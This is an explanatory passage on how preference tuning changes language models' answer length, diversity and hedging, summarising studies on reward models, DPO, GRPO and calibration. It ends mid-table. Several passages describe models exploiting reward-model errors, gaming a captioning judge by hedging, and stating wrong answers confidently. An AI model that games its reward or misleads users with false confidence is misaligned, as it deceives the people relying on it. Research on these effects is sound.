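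Changing the preference data could have a larger effect. The researchers removed pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. On Stack, this reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09, and training then shortened the assistant's answers from 203 tokens to 148. The simulated annotators still preferred these answers to the standard PPO answers 57% of the time.

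The same balancing failed on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted the raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62, so having equal numbers of long and short winners doesn't guarantee a reward model that ignores length.

The clearest sign that reinforcement learning doesn't lengthen answers by itself is an experiment in the paper's appendix, where Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to score harmlessness instead of helpfulness. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and training against it with PPO did not make the answers longer. This makes sense, since refusals are short and usually harmless.

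These experiments don't show that the extra length was worthless, since a gain that disappears among answers of similar length may still have come from useful content. In the paper's examples, some of the added length is useful and some isn't. When asked which mixture a strong magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model answered in one sentence, while the trained model wrote a paragraph that ended by attributing this mostly to choice and comfort.

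The study also didn't have people judge the finished assistants, and only its WebGPT training data came from people comparing answers directly. The study is good evidence that reward models of that period led to longer answers, but weaker evidence about whether people wanted them.

### Growth without a separate reward model

DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, can lengthen answers too. When Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on their three datasets, the average answer grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

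DPO starts from the rearranged formula above, which expresses the reward through the probabilities of the best policy and the starting model. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, the Z(x) terms cancel. One can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry model and train on the recorded choices. If w is the winning answer and l the losing one, the loss for that pair is:

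−log σ( β · log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − β · log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) )

Here σ is the logistic function. Each β · log(π/π₀) term acts as the reward for an answer, so researchers call it the implicit reward. If DPO fitted the preferences in the worked example perfectly, it would produce the same policy as training with a reward model, and the average answer would again be 272 tokens at β = 0.1.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the loss doesn't divide this sum by the number of tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in an answer by 0.01. At β = 0.1, a 100-token answer gains 0.1 in implicit reward and a 300-token answer gains 0.3. When the winning answer is longer, a small change to each of its tokens can therefore widen the gap in implicit reward between it and the losing answer. The probabilities at each step must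 add up to one, so the model has to make some tokens less likely to make others more likely, and one that it can make less likely is the token that ends the answer.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) claims to prove that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. According to the paper, a modified version that gives less weight to the extra tokens made answers 10–40% shorter and scored better than existing methods.

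Park and colleagues studied the growth with a model of 2.8 billion parameters and two sets of human preferences, one on conversations with an assistant and the other on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were slightly longer on average than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. Yet DPO produced answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of lengths in the data. A smaller β led to longer answers, as the formula predicts.

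The rule above accounts for a good part of this growth, though they present it as far out of proportion to the gap in the data. For the conversations, dividing the gap of 3.9 tokens by a β of 0.1 gives 39 extra tokens, about half the length of a typical answer. The observed growth was larger. At this β, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The rule is only rough here, because other models wrote the answers that the raters compared.

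Park and colleagues looked for an explanation in the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length accounted for 30–46% of the variation in the reward on answers the trained model wrote itself. They attribute this to DPO exploiting errors outside its training data, just as reinforcement learning exploits a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers.

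But some of that correlation would appear even if the model had no preference for length. On text that the trained model writes, the expected log ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so longer answers tend to have higher totals. Park and colleagues also trained models with a correction for length, and these showed the same correlation even though their answers stayed much closer to the original length. So DPO can clearly lengthen answers a lot even when the implicit reward looks unbiased on the training data, but it is less clear that Park and colleagues' diagnosis explains why.

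### A length effect that has nothing to do with raters

Many developers now train models on problems with checkable answers, often using an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

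Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that a detail of this calculation can make answers longer. GRPO divides the training signal for each answer by the number of tokens in it. If one answer in a group of four is right and scores 1, and the other three are wrong and score 0, each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. That works out to −0.0058 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.0014 per token for one of 400. Training therefore discourages the shorter wrong answer four times as strongly per token, and wrong answers gradually get longer.

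The effect is reversed for right answers, because training encourages short ones more strongly. Whether answers get longer or shorter overall should therefore depend on how often the model succeeds. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that on hard training questions, where most attempts fail, the division favours longer answers until the model can solve most of the questions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method similar to GRPO produced longer answers when the model learned from both right and wrong answers than when it learned only from right ones.

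A preference for length plays no part in this problem. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the program gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of length. The fix is to change the line of code that divides by length, since changing the preference data would have no effect.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small model on competition maths with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. In both cases, answers became longer while the model was improving. With GRPO they kept getting longer after the improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. Researchers had often taken growing length as a sign that a model was learning to reason at length. These results suggest that some of the growth comes from such learning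 and some from the division by length.

The practical effect of the division is uncertain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is modest in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance in a typical step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a later variant that uses the probabilities of whole answers. Developers have also changed how tokens are weighted. *λ-GRPO* (2025) contrasts GRPO, in which the tokens of a long answer share one reward, with DAPO, which gives every token in the batch equal weight.

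The same division can affect preference tuning, because developers also use GRPO with learned reward models. Liu and colleagues also found it in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the division may have contributed to the growth in length they measured. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because their PPO run with the harmlessness reward did not lengthen the answers.

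### Do current reward models still cause growth?

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, against a learned reward model. Its answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, doubled in length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper's GRPO objective doesn't divide by answer length, so if the code matches the formula, such division can't have caused the growth. The most likely cause is then the reward model's preferences, which is also how Li and colleagues explain length growth in preference tuning generally.

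In other recent experiments, answers grew only slightly or got shorter. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base against a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Training on 5,000 chat prompts lengthened the model's answers on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, by 9%, from 668 tokens to 729. Training on maths problems instead shortened them to 400 tokens. Most of the improvement from chat prompts didn't depend on longer answers, since the model's win rate rose from 4.3% to 61.2% on a measure that adjusts for length.

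The reward model that Yin and colleagues used may not give a constant bonus for every token. If it did, the best policy would write answers up to the training limit of 3,072 tokens, because they used no KL penalty (β = 0). Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models give padded answers lower scores. A negative slope in the formula makes answers shorter, so a slope of −0.002 in the worked example would lower the mean from 200 tokens to 128 at β = 0.1.

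The starting model may also matter. Yin and colleagues began with a base model, and base models often keep writing after they have answered the question. Training could have removed some of that extra text while making the answers themselves longer, and these two changes can't be separated using total length alone. Li and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to answer questions, so the doubling in length they found is easier to interpret.

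Reinforcement learning on checkable problems doesn't always lengthen answers. *λ-GRPO* describes current methods as "almost always" having a strong bias towards length. But in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median answer got shorter as training went on, for both Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. The paper suggests that shorter answers may have helped the models finish within the token limit.

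Total token counts can also be misleading for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open reasoning model, describes a rapid increase in length during preference tuning. Most of it was in the reasoning, but the reward model judged only the final answer, so NVIDIA distinguishes the increase from reward hacking. A user who reads only the final answer might see little of the increase, even though the model takes longer to reply and costs more to run.

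## Does preference tuning make answers more generic?

People who call an assistant generic may mean that a single answer contains little specific information, which is vagueness as defined earlier, or that many answers resemble one another. An assistant can have either fault without the other, and researchers measure them differently.

A person or a language model can measure how specific an answer is by splitting it into separate claims and counting those that someone could prove wrong. If someone asks how to grow tomatoes on a balcony, the vague answer "Tomatoes thrive with proper care and the right conditions" contains no such claims. An answer that recommends a pot of at least 20 litres, six hours of sun a day, and watering whenever the top of the soil is dry contains three. Longer answers have room for more claims, so it helps to count them per hundred words as well.

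Readers can tell that a model's answers are alike only by comparing several of them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, print three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and she leaves behind a man called Liam. Yet all three stories are specific, with a worn copy of *Wuthering Heights* in one and a bookmark between pages 107 and 108 in another.

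A program can compare the wording of answers like these by counting how many distinct short sequences of words they contain. To compare their meaning, it uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, and diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers.

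The answers can come from one prompt or from many. If D is any measure of the diversity of a set of answers, then over N prompts:

Per-input diversity = (1/N) · Σ D(several answers to prompt i)

Across-input diversity = D(one answer to each of the N prompts)

A model with low per-input diversity gives nearly the same reply each time someone asks the same question. If its across-input diversity is low, its replies sound alike even when the questions differ.

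The studies below mostly measure how similar answers are to each other. The evidence on vagueness is less direct. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour vague answers more than people do, but did not check whether training an assistant with those models makes it vaguer.

### What changes at the preference stage

The classic study is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference tuning that uses a reward model. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, first on human-written summaries and then with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries before the PPO stage and 16 after it.

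Their main results are for a Llama model with seven billion parameters. They also trained OPT models, an older family, and the largest of these (6.7 billion parameters) scored as follows:

| Diversity | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, same post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

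After RLHF, the model wrote almost the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as before. The smaller OPT models and the Llama model did lose some variety of meaning across posts, though the Llama model lost far less across posts than on a single post.

RLHF also helped the Llama model's summaries win more comparisons, including on news articles, which the model had not trained on. Someone who wants a Reddit post summarized may need only one good summary, not 16 different ones.

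Kirk and colleagues' strong result is for short summaries, and it is unclear how far it extends to chatbots. They also tested models trained to follow general instructions, which are closer to ChatGPT, and found no meaningful differences in diversity, but this test was inconclusive. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, and note that RLHF made the answers longer, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

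Zhang and colleagues found a clearer drop in a more recent model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. They asked it to continue poems and measured the diversity of meaning at each training stage, which was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and 10.8% after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning removed more of the variety, but the preference stage nearly halved what was left. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the two stages affect diversity differently. "Mode collapse" is the usual name for this narrowing onto a few likely answers.

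However, the preference stage does not always have a large effect. In Parikh's test of one-word answers, described earlier, DPO hardly changed how conventional OLMo's answers were. One possible reason is that a single word leaves little room for style, while a poem can become conventional in its imagery, rhythm and opening line.

### Several answers gathered into one

Answers can become less varied without giving users less information. Lake, Choi and Durrett (*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, 2024) propose that a tuned model combines information into one long answer that the base model would have spread over several short ones. If someone asks five times whether remote work is good for productivity, a base model might say yes three times and no twice. A tuned model might explain both sides every time, making its five answers more alike but each one more informative.

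They tested this on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended ones, such as who the greatest woman in history is. They compared a Llama 2 base model, the same model with a few example answers in its prompt, and Llama 2 Chat, Meta's tuned version. They also included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a different base model. The similarity score is the number of word stems that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either.

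| | Controversial: similarity | Controversial: length | Open-ended: similarity | Open-ended: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.17 | 37 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Llama 2 base with examples | 0.23 | 203 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 0.34 | 552 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 98 | 0.36 | 355 |

The tuned Llama answers were longer and more alike, as the theory predicts. Lake and colleagues then checked whether tuning had removed useful content. For each tuned answer, they sampled five base-model answers and had GPT-4 judge how helpful each one was and how much of it the tuned answer covered. When the tuned answer left out much of a base answer, that base answer was usually unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the tuned model much more often presented both sides.

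This is good evidence that some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. It also supports a more favourable view of longer answers than the previous section did, since some of the extra length is content that a user would otherwise have to ask for repeatedly. But someone who wants a recommendation may find a plain yes or no more useful than an answer that gives both sides.

The comparison doesn't isolate preference tuning, because Llama 2 Chat differs from the base model in all of its later training. The middle row of the table suggests that preferences are only part of the cause. Adding a few examples to the prompt, without further training, produced about a third of the rise in similarity on the controversial questions and a little over half on the open-ended ones. Much of the sameness may come from answering as an assistant instead of continuing a web page.

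The score also tends to rise with length, because two long answers on one topic will share more common words than two short ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions were the most alike, though they were only about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, so gathering content into longer answers cannot fully explain the similarity. It also doesn't explain the stories about Elara, because one short story does not contain the other stories the model might have written.

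### A preference for the familiar

Zhang and colleagues blame the preference data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may choose the more typical of two equally good answers. They call this typicality bias, and model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the base model, α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise. If α is positive, an answer that is more probable under the base model gets a higher reward than an equally good but more unusual one.

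Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Among equally good answers, training raises each probability to the power γ and rescales the results so they add up to one. Since γ is above 1, common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

For example, suppose a base model asked for a metaphor about time gives a river in 40% of its answers, a thief in 30%, a weaver in 20% and a candle in 10%. Suppose also that the four metaphors are equally good and that β = 0.1.

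| | River | Thief | Weaver | Candle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| α = 0.1 (γ = 2) | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| α = 0.4 (γ = 5) | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.1% |

With α = 0.4, raters would choose the river over the candle only about 64% of the time, but a model trained on that mild preference almost never mentions a candle.

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

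Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer is often both more predictable and more helpful, so α may partly measure clarity. Length could also contribute, because words usually become easier to predict later in a text. Zhang and colleagues measured average likelihood per token, so a preference for longer answers could look like a preference for typical ones.

Because of the per-token average, 0.57 also can't be used directly in the formula, which uses the probability of the whole answer. That probability falls with every extra token, so the formula would reward shorter answers if taken literally. Typicality bias may help explain why answers are alike, but it doesn't explain why they are long.

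Kirk and colleagues report a result that is harder to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that a larger KL penalty β makes γ smaller and preserves more variety. When they raised the penalty on their Llama summariser, trying values from 0.01 to 1.0, its summaries of the same post became less varied and generally worse. They do not explain why. Their runs may have ended far from the best policy, as Singhal and colleagues' may have too, but until someone finds the cause, the result counts against relying on the formula for real models.

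Another, simpler explanation doesn't need typicality bias. Training magnifies any consistent preference among raters, as it does with length, so even a mild preference for rivers over candles would make answers more alike, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues' theory adds a reason why those preferences would favour what the base model already says most often.

### Asking for several answers at once

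If tuning mostly changes which answer a model gives by default, the model should still be able to give others. Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method to elicit them, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, for example, instead of one joke. The most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most stereotypical joke, but a plausible reply to a request for five has to contain different jokes.

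In creative writing, this raised the measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. On the Tülu 3 poems, diversity stayed around 30% after DPO, compared with 10.8% for ordinary requests. Thirty people per task also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
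| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list did nearly all the work. For poems and stories, the probabilities made more difference.

An independent test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) was less favourable. It compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that just asks for all the answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple prompt covered 92.8% of the valid answers and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Moving the verbalized-sampling instruction from the system prompt to the user's message raised its coverage to 87.2%. With Llama 8B, asking for probabilities helped slightly.

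Tuning thus leaves some variety in the model, and users can recover it without retraining. But most people ask for one answer, so they still get the default.

### Similar answers from different developers

Models from different companies also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

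These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but they describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, make a stricter comparison, pairing answers to the same request that express different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them were above 0.8. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore weak evidence that they have the same ideas. However, the answers in *Artificial Hivemind* still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

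Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, where metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Some answers made more than one comparison. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer choices such as a train or a glacier. In a set of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2% used rivers and only 3.3% used weaving. One metaphor did dominate, but it was wrong to describe the answers as two clusters. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

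Neither study gave people the same request for metaphors, so it is unknown how much more varied human answers would be. Both studies also tested finished models, so they cannot show which stage of training is responsible. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear and suggest shared training data or text generated by other models. Such text can enter training through the demonstrations, as GPT-4o's answers did for Tülu 3, so a model could pick up metaphors that another assistant often uses before its own preference tuning.

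## Does preference tuning make assistants hedge more, or less?

Researchers have reported both more and less hedging after preference tuning. OpenAI suspected that it had taught InstructGPT to hedge too much, while later studies found that preference-tuned models express more confidence than models without it. The evidence for greater confidence is better because it includes tests of the same models before and after preference tuning. But the studies partly measure different things, so both reports could be right.

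### OpenAI's suspicion about InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT "can overly hedge". Given a simple question, it sometimes replied that there was no single answer and listed several possibilities, even when one answer was fairly clear. In their example, the cannonball question mentioned earlier, the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode completely. InstructGPT's reply listed factors such as the cannonball's density and its distance from the pumpkin before including obliteration among the more likely outcomes.

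"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) suggests that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because contractors were told to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. The contractors may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

The researchers were reporting an impression from using the model and did not count hedges. They compared its pumpkin answer only with one in which the base model, GPT-3, described a pumpkin as a strong magnet that would pull the cannonball in. The example therefore can't show whether the hedging came from the demonstrations or from the preference stage.

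Other instructions may have discouraged hedging. The contractors labelling the training data had to put helpfulness above truthfulness. OpenAI reversed this order for its final evaluations, but even those instructions warned against some hedges. For example, if a question wrongly assumed that a politician had gone to jail, the answer was supposed to correct the mistake, not say "It's not totally clear".

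### The opposite finding

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, all now obsolete. They asked 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 instructions, most of which told the model to express how sure it was. They searched the answers for expressions of certainty (strengtheners) and uncertainty (weakeners).

Without any extra instruction, at most 5% of answers contained either strengtheners or weakeners. Across prompts with an added instruction, 20% of answers contained strengtheners and 14% contained weakeners. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and those with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but nearly half of the confidently worded answers were wrong. Claude 2, however, used strengtheners and weakeners more evenly,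 and two smaller models used more weakeners than strengtheners.

Zhou and colleagues compared three models from the GPT-3 family to find out where the confidence came from: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with RLHF. The first two used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. The Llama 2 base and chat models differed in the same way, but the chat models had been through both fine-tuning and RLHF. The GPT-3 comparison is therefore better evidence of the preference stage's effect, although the GPT-3 models were separate commercial models and may have differed in other ways.

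InstructGPT also came from GPT-3, so the conflict with OpenAI's report is not simply a difference between model families.

### From the raters to the reward model

Zhou and colleagues next tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, the oldest of the five that Fein and colleagues later studied. They used it to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" The replies contained phrases common in language models' output, such as "I think it's".

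Twenty-five people also saw similar questions, each with only the beginning of a reply, and said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. The questions were about obscure capitals so that people would have to judge the reply by its wording.

| Wording | How often people relied on it | Mean reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's...") | 86.3% | 4.03 |
| Strengthener ("I'm certain it's...") | 89.4% | 0.82 |
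| Weakener ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") | 9.5% | −1.86 |

People treated plain statements almost the same as explicitly confident ones, so a model can mislead them just by leaving out expressions of uncertainty. The reward model scored plain statements much higher than explicitly confident or hedged ones, and scored hedged ones lowest.

The raters' choices were much more even. In the datasets used to train the reward model, weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Where only one text in a pair had weakeners, the text without them won about 53% of the time, or somewhat more often if other pairs had weakeners in both texts. The reward model's scores, put into the Bradley-Terry formula, give a plain statement a more than 99% chance of beating a weakened one.

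The raters' small preference therefore doesn't explain the size of the reward model's penalty. The training texts included summaries and long answers, where "perhaps" may matter less than in a reply about a capital city. Hedged texts may also have lost because they were worse in other ways, since people who write or select good answers may know more and hedge less. Zhou and colleagues' tally doesn't control for the quality of the texts.

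Still, training on even a 53% preference for unhedged answers could noticeably reduce hedging. Suppose the reward model copies that preference exactly, the answers are otherwise equally good, and β = 0.1. The raters' odds of 1.12 to 1 in favour of the unhedged answer are then raised to the tenth power, which gives about 3.2 to 1. If training reached the optimal policy, a model that had hedged in 20% of its answers would hedge in about 7%.

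The raters did not favour strengtheners either: these were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). RLHF models could still use more strengtheners because most of Zhou and colleagues' instructions told the models to express a level of confidence. A plain statement would have ignored that request, which left weakeners and strengtheners, and raters chose weakeners 8% less often than strengtheners.

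### Do newer reward models penalise doubt?

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, testing a Llama 3 model before and after PPO and a Tülu 2 model before and after DPO. Each model answered common-sense questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread across the scale before preference tuning and bunched near the top afterwards.

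Leng and colleagues then took answers from a test set for reward models and added a line stating either high confidence (7 to 10) or low confidence (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with the high number than with the low one, even when people had rejected that answer.

Leng and colleagues also corrected a reward model by training it to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Compared with ordinary PPO, training Llama 3 8B against the corrected model lowered its calibration error on school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A control run with the same prompts but the original reward model was less well calibrated, which is good evidence that the reward model contributed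 to the overconfidence.

These experiments used stated numbers, and a model might write "confidence: 9" without changing the rest of its answer. Fein and colleagues tested ordinary wording in 2026 by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning and maths. For a reward model that can do the task, they argue, the right order from best to worst is:

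1. a correct answer stated directly
2. a correct answer with doubt
3. a wrong answer with doubt
4. a wrong answer stated directly

All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong answers, so they reversed the last two. Their accuracy in picking the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. Four of the five were close to the best available, so the preference for confidence is not limited to the old OpenAssistant model. By contrast, some newer reward models penalise length, which older ones rewarded.

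The newer models do seem to contain information about when hedging is appropriate. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activations that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. The models then favoured direct answers on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers on questions where they had not. Their general bias against hedging had obscured this more useful pattern.

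A plausible reason for disliking hedging is that confident wording makes mistakes harder to notice, as Hosking and colleagues found with crowdworkers. But Leng's and Fein's tests used no new human judgments, so they don't show how much of the reward models' bias came from people.

### More caveats and more confidence at once

An assistant can add caveats while becoming more confident about its main claim. Suppose someone asks whether to repot an orchid while it is in flower. A model might reply like this before preference tuning (both replies are invented):

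> I think you should probably wait, because repotting might make it drop its flowers.

After tuning, it might reply:

> It's better to wait until it has finished flowering, because repotting an orchid in bloom makes it drop its flowers. This is general information only, growing conditions vary from home to home, and a local nursery can give you advice about your plant.

The first reply has three weakeners ("I think", "probably" and "might") and no caveats. The second has three caveats and no weakeners. If repotting makes the flowers drop in 70% of cases, "might" is reasonable and "makes" is too strong. The caveats don't correct this, because none of them is about how likely the plant is to keep its flowers.

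Whether the second reply hedges more than the first depends on the measure. Zhou and colleagues' method counts weakeners, so it would show a decrease. *Jagged Judges* (2026) scores hedging from 1 to 5, and treats opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats all as hedging. An answer with one minor caveat or a brief acknowledgement of complexity scores 2, and one with multiple caveats scores 3, so the second reply would probably score higher. A single hedging score can therefore hide a change that matters to the person with the orchid.

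The cannonball answer hedges in yet another way. "There is no way to accurately predict what will happen" contains no weakener and is a confident claim, though a doubtful one. It hedges by treating a question with a fairly clear answer as if it had none. Zhou and colleagues could hardly detect this with their multiple-choice questions, since each had one correct option. The same preference tuning could make a model more confident when asked about capital cities and more evasive on questions like the cannonball one.

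Lake and colleagues found that the tuned Llama 2 model tends to present both sides of controversial questions. This is appropriate where informed people disagree. The cannonball answer may be the same habit applied to a question with a clear answer, but Lake and colleagues did not test such questions or isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### Other sources of caution

Raters' instructions can also affect whether preference tuning makes a model hedge more or less. OpenAI asked for humility, while other developers may ask for direct answers or leave the choice to the rater. In a controlled test, researchers would give two groups of raters different instructions, have them compare the same answers, and train a model on each group's choices. Neither OpenAI nor Zhou and colleagues did this.

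Automated rewards can also encourage hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images, in which a judge compares individual claims. A model could game the judge by hedging systematically, so the method penalises uncertain phrases. It allows some without penalty, and more in longer captions, but each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905. Five extra phrases reduce the reward to about 61% of its original value. Captioning is a different task from answering questions, but the example shows that optimisation doesn't always favour confidence. A judge encourages hedging if it deducts more for a false claim than for a hedged one. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that developers can also remove hedges by accident when they penalise length.

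Disclaimers may have more to do with safety than with uncertainty. OpenAI's labelling form for InstructGPT had a box for marking answers that gave harmful advice, and a warning might have helped an answer avoid that mark. A model could also learn to add warnings from demonstrations of safe answers, before any preference tuning. Zhou, Leng and their colleagues measured expressions of confidence but did not count disclaimers at each stage, so they did not test this explanation.

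A model may also write more when it is uncertain of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation and compare it to human hesitation. They chose questions with answers of one to three words, prompted 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4 gave verbose replies 50.4% of the time. Average rates ranged from 13.6% for Llama 3 70B to 74.2% for Mistral 7B.

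Reading incorrect or incomplete replies revealed five patterns: repeating the question, giving vague answers, listing several answers, and adding unnecessary detail or formatting. One model described the size of a dataset as "It is very large" when the correct answer was 3,029. Another replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the teenagers in a story had to wear bunny costumes. Both replies avoid committing to a specific answer, but neither includes a statement that the model is unsure.

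Verbose replies came with higher measured uncertainty on all five datasets. They were also less accurate on some tasks, with a gap of 27.6 percentage points on questions about research papers. But hard questions could cause both the uncertainty and the extra words, and replies as short as four tokens counted as verbose. The 14-model comparison also doesn't separate models before preference tuning from models after it. Verbosity compensation could explain some vague or evasive answers, but these results don't show whether preference tuning makes them more common.

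### When expressing doubt helps

A hedge is useful if it helps the reader decide what to do. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a game where people saw an imaginary assistant's answers to 50 questions about capital cities. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look up the answer scored zero. Half of the answers were wrong, so relying on every answer would also score zero.

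In one version of the game, Marvin used strengtheners for right answers and weakeners for wrong ones. People soon learned to trust the wording, and 97% of their decisions were correct. In the other versions, Marvin's wording was misleading for five answers during the first 20 rounds:

| Marvin's wording | Correct decisions in the early rounds | Correct decisions later |
|---|---|---|
| Too confident about five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
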